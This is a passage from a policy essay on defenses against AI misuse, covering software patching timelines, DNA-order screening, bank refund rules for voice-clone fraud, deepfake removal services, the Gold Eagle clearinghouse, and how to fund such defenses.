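New York's alternative was very expensive, so the city could offer a lot of money. It also had few people to pay. Forest covers 72 to 93 percent of the land around each main reservoir, and the farm program had drawn up plans for only 449 farms. The $253 million is more than $560,000 per farm. The city also had legal power to regulate the watershed and seize land there, so it had something to give up in return for the towns' cooperation.

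Des Moines has none of these advantages. The Raccoon River, one of the city's two main water sources, drains roughly 1.7 million acres of cropland. If the utility gave farmers the $3.1 million it might spend on a season of nitrate removal, they would get less than $2 an acre. Iowa has paid about $30 an acre to persuade farmers just to try cover crops. The utility has no authority over farms, and its lawsuit against the drainage districts failed.

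A bargain like New York's won't work with the users of open-weight models. Nobody knows who all the potential blackmailers are, and paying them to stop would attract more. It could work with the people who maintain free software that banks, hospitals and cloud companies rely on. Much of the internet used OpenSSL for encryption, but the project had been getting only about $2,000 a year in donations when researchers found a serious flaw in it, called Heartbleed, in 2014. Large technology companies, which had a lot to lose and only a few maintainers to pay, then set up a fund of several million dollars for such projects.

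### Which defenses work whatever model a criminal uses?

| Harm | Defense | Who has to act | What gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Find and repair software flaws first | Software makers and their customers | Attacks on equipment that nobody updates |
| Biological weapons | Check orders for synthetic DNA | DNA suppliers | Orders to careless suppliers, disguised orders |
| Fraud | Check and delay suspicious payments | Banks | Cash and cryptocurrency |
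| Sexual deepfakes | Help victims get images removed | Platforms and support services | Images kept private, sites that ignore requests |

Someone who wanted to build a virus from scratch would probably order pieces of its DNA from a company that makes them. Many of these companies compare orders with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. In a 2024 test, Rey Edison and colleagues at MIT sent disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus to 38 companies, and 36 shipped them. In 2025, Microsoft researchers showed that AI could redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them. After its makers updated the software, it caught about 97 percent of the versions most likely to work.

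Voluntary screening of DNA orders leaves a large gap even if most suppliers do it well, because an attacker needs only one careless supplier. In 2024 the US government told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen, but this didn't apply to private buyers. A law requiring every supplier to screen would be fairly easy to enforce, because there are far fewer DNA suppliers than people running AI models. Machines that let laboratories make DNA themselves would need similar checks.

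Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most people whom criminals trick into transferring money, up to £85,000. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money split the cost, so both have a reason to stop suspicious payments. That reason applies whichever AI model the criminals used to clone a voice. Results so far are mixed. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, reported losses of about £450 million from these scams in 2024, 2 percent less than the year before, but losses rose again in the first half of 2025. In the United States, banks usually don't have to refund a payment the customer approved.

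StopNCII, a free service run by a British charity, lets adults make a digital fingerprint of an intimate image of themselves, including a deepfake, on their own phone. Participating platforms can then block matching uploads without the victim having to send them the image. But the victim has to know about the image and have a copy, and the person who made it can make another.

### Is there enough time to prepare?

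Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that governments should concentrate on such defenses. She starts from the falling cost of matching any given AI ability, the same trend that weakens compute thresholds. A government can keep track of the few computing centers able to train the best models. But to keep a fixed ability, such as helping a beginner attack a power grid, away from criminals, it has to watch more people every year, and eventually anyone with a good gaming computer.

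Toner expects such controls to become invasive and ineffective. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* adds that nuclear controls could rely on enriched uranium being hard to get, and still took decades of diplomacy and some military force.

But Toner doesn't think governments can simply accept the spread of dangerous abilities. The time before an ability spreads is an "adaptation buffer", when defenders know what criminals will soon be able to do. Governments can lengthen it by forecasting dangers earlier or by modestly delaying the release of weights. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) likewise treats adaptation as a complement to limits on models.

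For hacking, the buffer has recently been four to seven months. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, reported that software makers took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it found in 2021. Their customers then had to install the fixes. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organizations took about 55 days to repair half of the critical flaws that attackers were already using. After 180 days, 20 percent were still open, and after a year, 8 percent were.

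The table combines these figures on the assumption that someone reports a flaw on the day a closed model can first find it. The last column is an estimate based on Verizon's numbers.

| Time until an open model can find the flaw | Time left to install the fix | Repairs still undone |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 68 days | About 45% |
| 7 months | 158 days | About 25% |
| 12 months | 313 days | About 11% |

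The buffer therefore allows enough time to prevent many attacks, but not to complete all the repairs. Extending it from four months to seven, for example by withholding a model's weights for longer, would cut the unfinished repairs by almost half.

Most repairs probably take longer than this, because defenders won't find every flaw on the first day and organizations first fix the flaws attackers are already using. Publishing a fix can also show attackers where the flaw was, as the Firefox experiment demonstrated. In 2017 the WannaCry worm disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, 59 days after Microsoft released a fix. Phones and browsers get fixes much sooner because they usually update themselves.

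AI can find software flaws and write fixes faster, but a hospital still has to test each fix and restart its machines. In 2019 the Cyentia Institute, a security research firm, found that a typical organization repaired only about one in ten of its open flaws each month. If AI finds three times as many flaws, the backlog may grow.

Four to seven months would be too short to develop a vaccine for a new virus. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorization, which was exceptionally fast. Governments could stockpile masks or require DNA screening in less time, if they acted at once. Toner acknowledges that the strategy could fail if AI advances very quickly or several dangers arrive together.

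### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

The US government has begun to use the buffer for software. The June executive order told the Treasury and other agencies to form a clearinghouse "in voluntary collaboration with the AI industry" (quoted in Mayer Brown, 2026). The White House (2026) launched it on July 14 as Gold Eagle. It collects reports of software flaws, checks and ranks them, and coordinates repairs, so that companies don't all spend time scanning the same code.

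Gold Eagle uses the government's existing powers and resources. It mainly coordinates repairs and doesn't order companies to make them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). At the launch, the administration hadn't said which agency would run it day to day.

Experts interviewed in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government was promising too much but that Gold Eagle could help organizations decide what to fix first. To see how much that could help, suppose a hospital has 1,000 open flaws and can repair 100 a month, and attackers will use 30 of them. If it picks flaws at random, it will repair about three of those 30 in the first month. With a perfect ranking, it would repair all 30.

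Someone still has to help the hospital do the work. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) normally works with operators of essential services, but the White House left it out of a new AI task force this fall. Experts interviewed for *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* (Geller, 2026) said this could make it harder for the task force to work with those operators.

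### Which harms have no adequate defense?

A company can repair its software, but a woman has no reliable way to stop someone from training an add-on file on her photographs. She could remove her pictures from the internet, but a classmate or colleague can take new ones, and she would be giving up part of ordinary life because of what somebody else might do. Des Moines residents had to stop watering their lawns for a similar reason, though they had far less at stake.

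Removal services can limit how widely an image spreads, which prevents much of the harm to some victims. But they do nothing about child abuse images that an offender makes and keeps at home. To address those images, governments have to act against the people who make the images or the tools, even though that is difficult.

Some equipment is also very hard to defend. Hospital scanners and factory controllers can stay in use for decades, sometimes long after the manufacturer stops supplying fixes. Their owners can disconnect them from the internet or replace them, but a small water utility may be unable to afford either.

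### Who should pay for defense?

In both water cases, the people who drank the water paid to deal with pollution others caused. Garcia told the city council that water and sewer customers provide almost all of her department's money. Making them pay seems unfair, and it can make the problem worse. An Iowa farmer saves nothing when less fertilizer washes into the river, so the utility's costs can keep rising. Likewise, if banks and hospitals absorb the harm from AI misuse, developers have less reason to prevent it.

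A town can't leave nitrate in its water until a court decides who is responsible. A government can pay for protection first and recover the money later, as New Hampshire did from Exxon. It can also charge the cost to whoever can reduce the harm. Britain's refund rule does this with banks, although they may pass some of the cost on to their customers. A government could also require software makers to supply fixes for as long as people normally use a product, so that they can't leave customers with flaws that would be cheap to repair.

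A fee on licensed developers could pay for the rest. Suppose the government wants $200 million a year to help hospitals and small utilities repair their software, and licensed developers together earn $100 billion a year. A fee of 0.2 percent of revenue would raise that amount. Lab A, the hypothetical closed developer, earns about $6.7 billion a year and would pay $13 million. Lab B, which gives its weights away, would pay $200,000. Lab C, the foreign developer whose model is too small to license, would pay nothing.

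Lab A could fairly object that it would be paying mostly for the misuse of other companies' models. But criminals misuse closed models too, and the same repairs protect against both kinds of misuse. Basing the fee on training compute would shift more of it to Lab B, which may have little revenue to pay it. Either way, the fee would raise money but give developers little reason to be careful, because it would be the same for a safe model as for a dangerous one.

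The United States already has a fund somewhat like this for toxic waste. Under the Superfund program, taxes on oil and chemical companies help fund the cleanup of sites whose polluters have disappeared or can't pay. Congress let the taxes lapse at the end of 1995 and didn't start bringing them back until 2022. In the meantime, the program relied increasingly on ordinary taxpayers.
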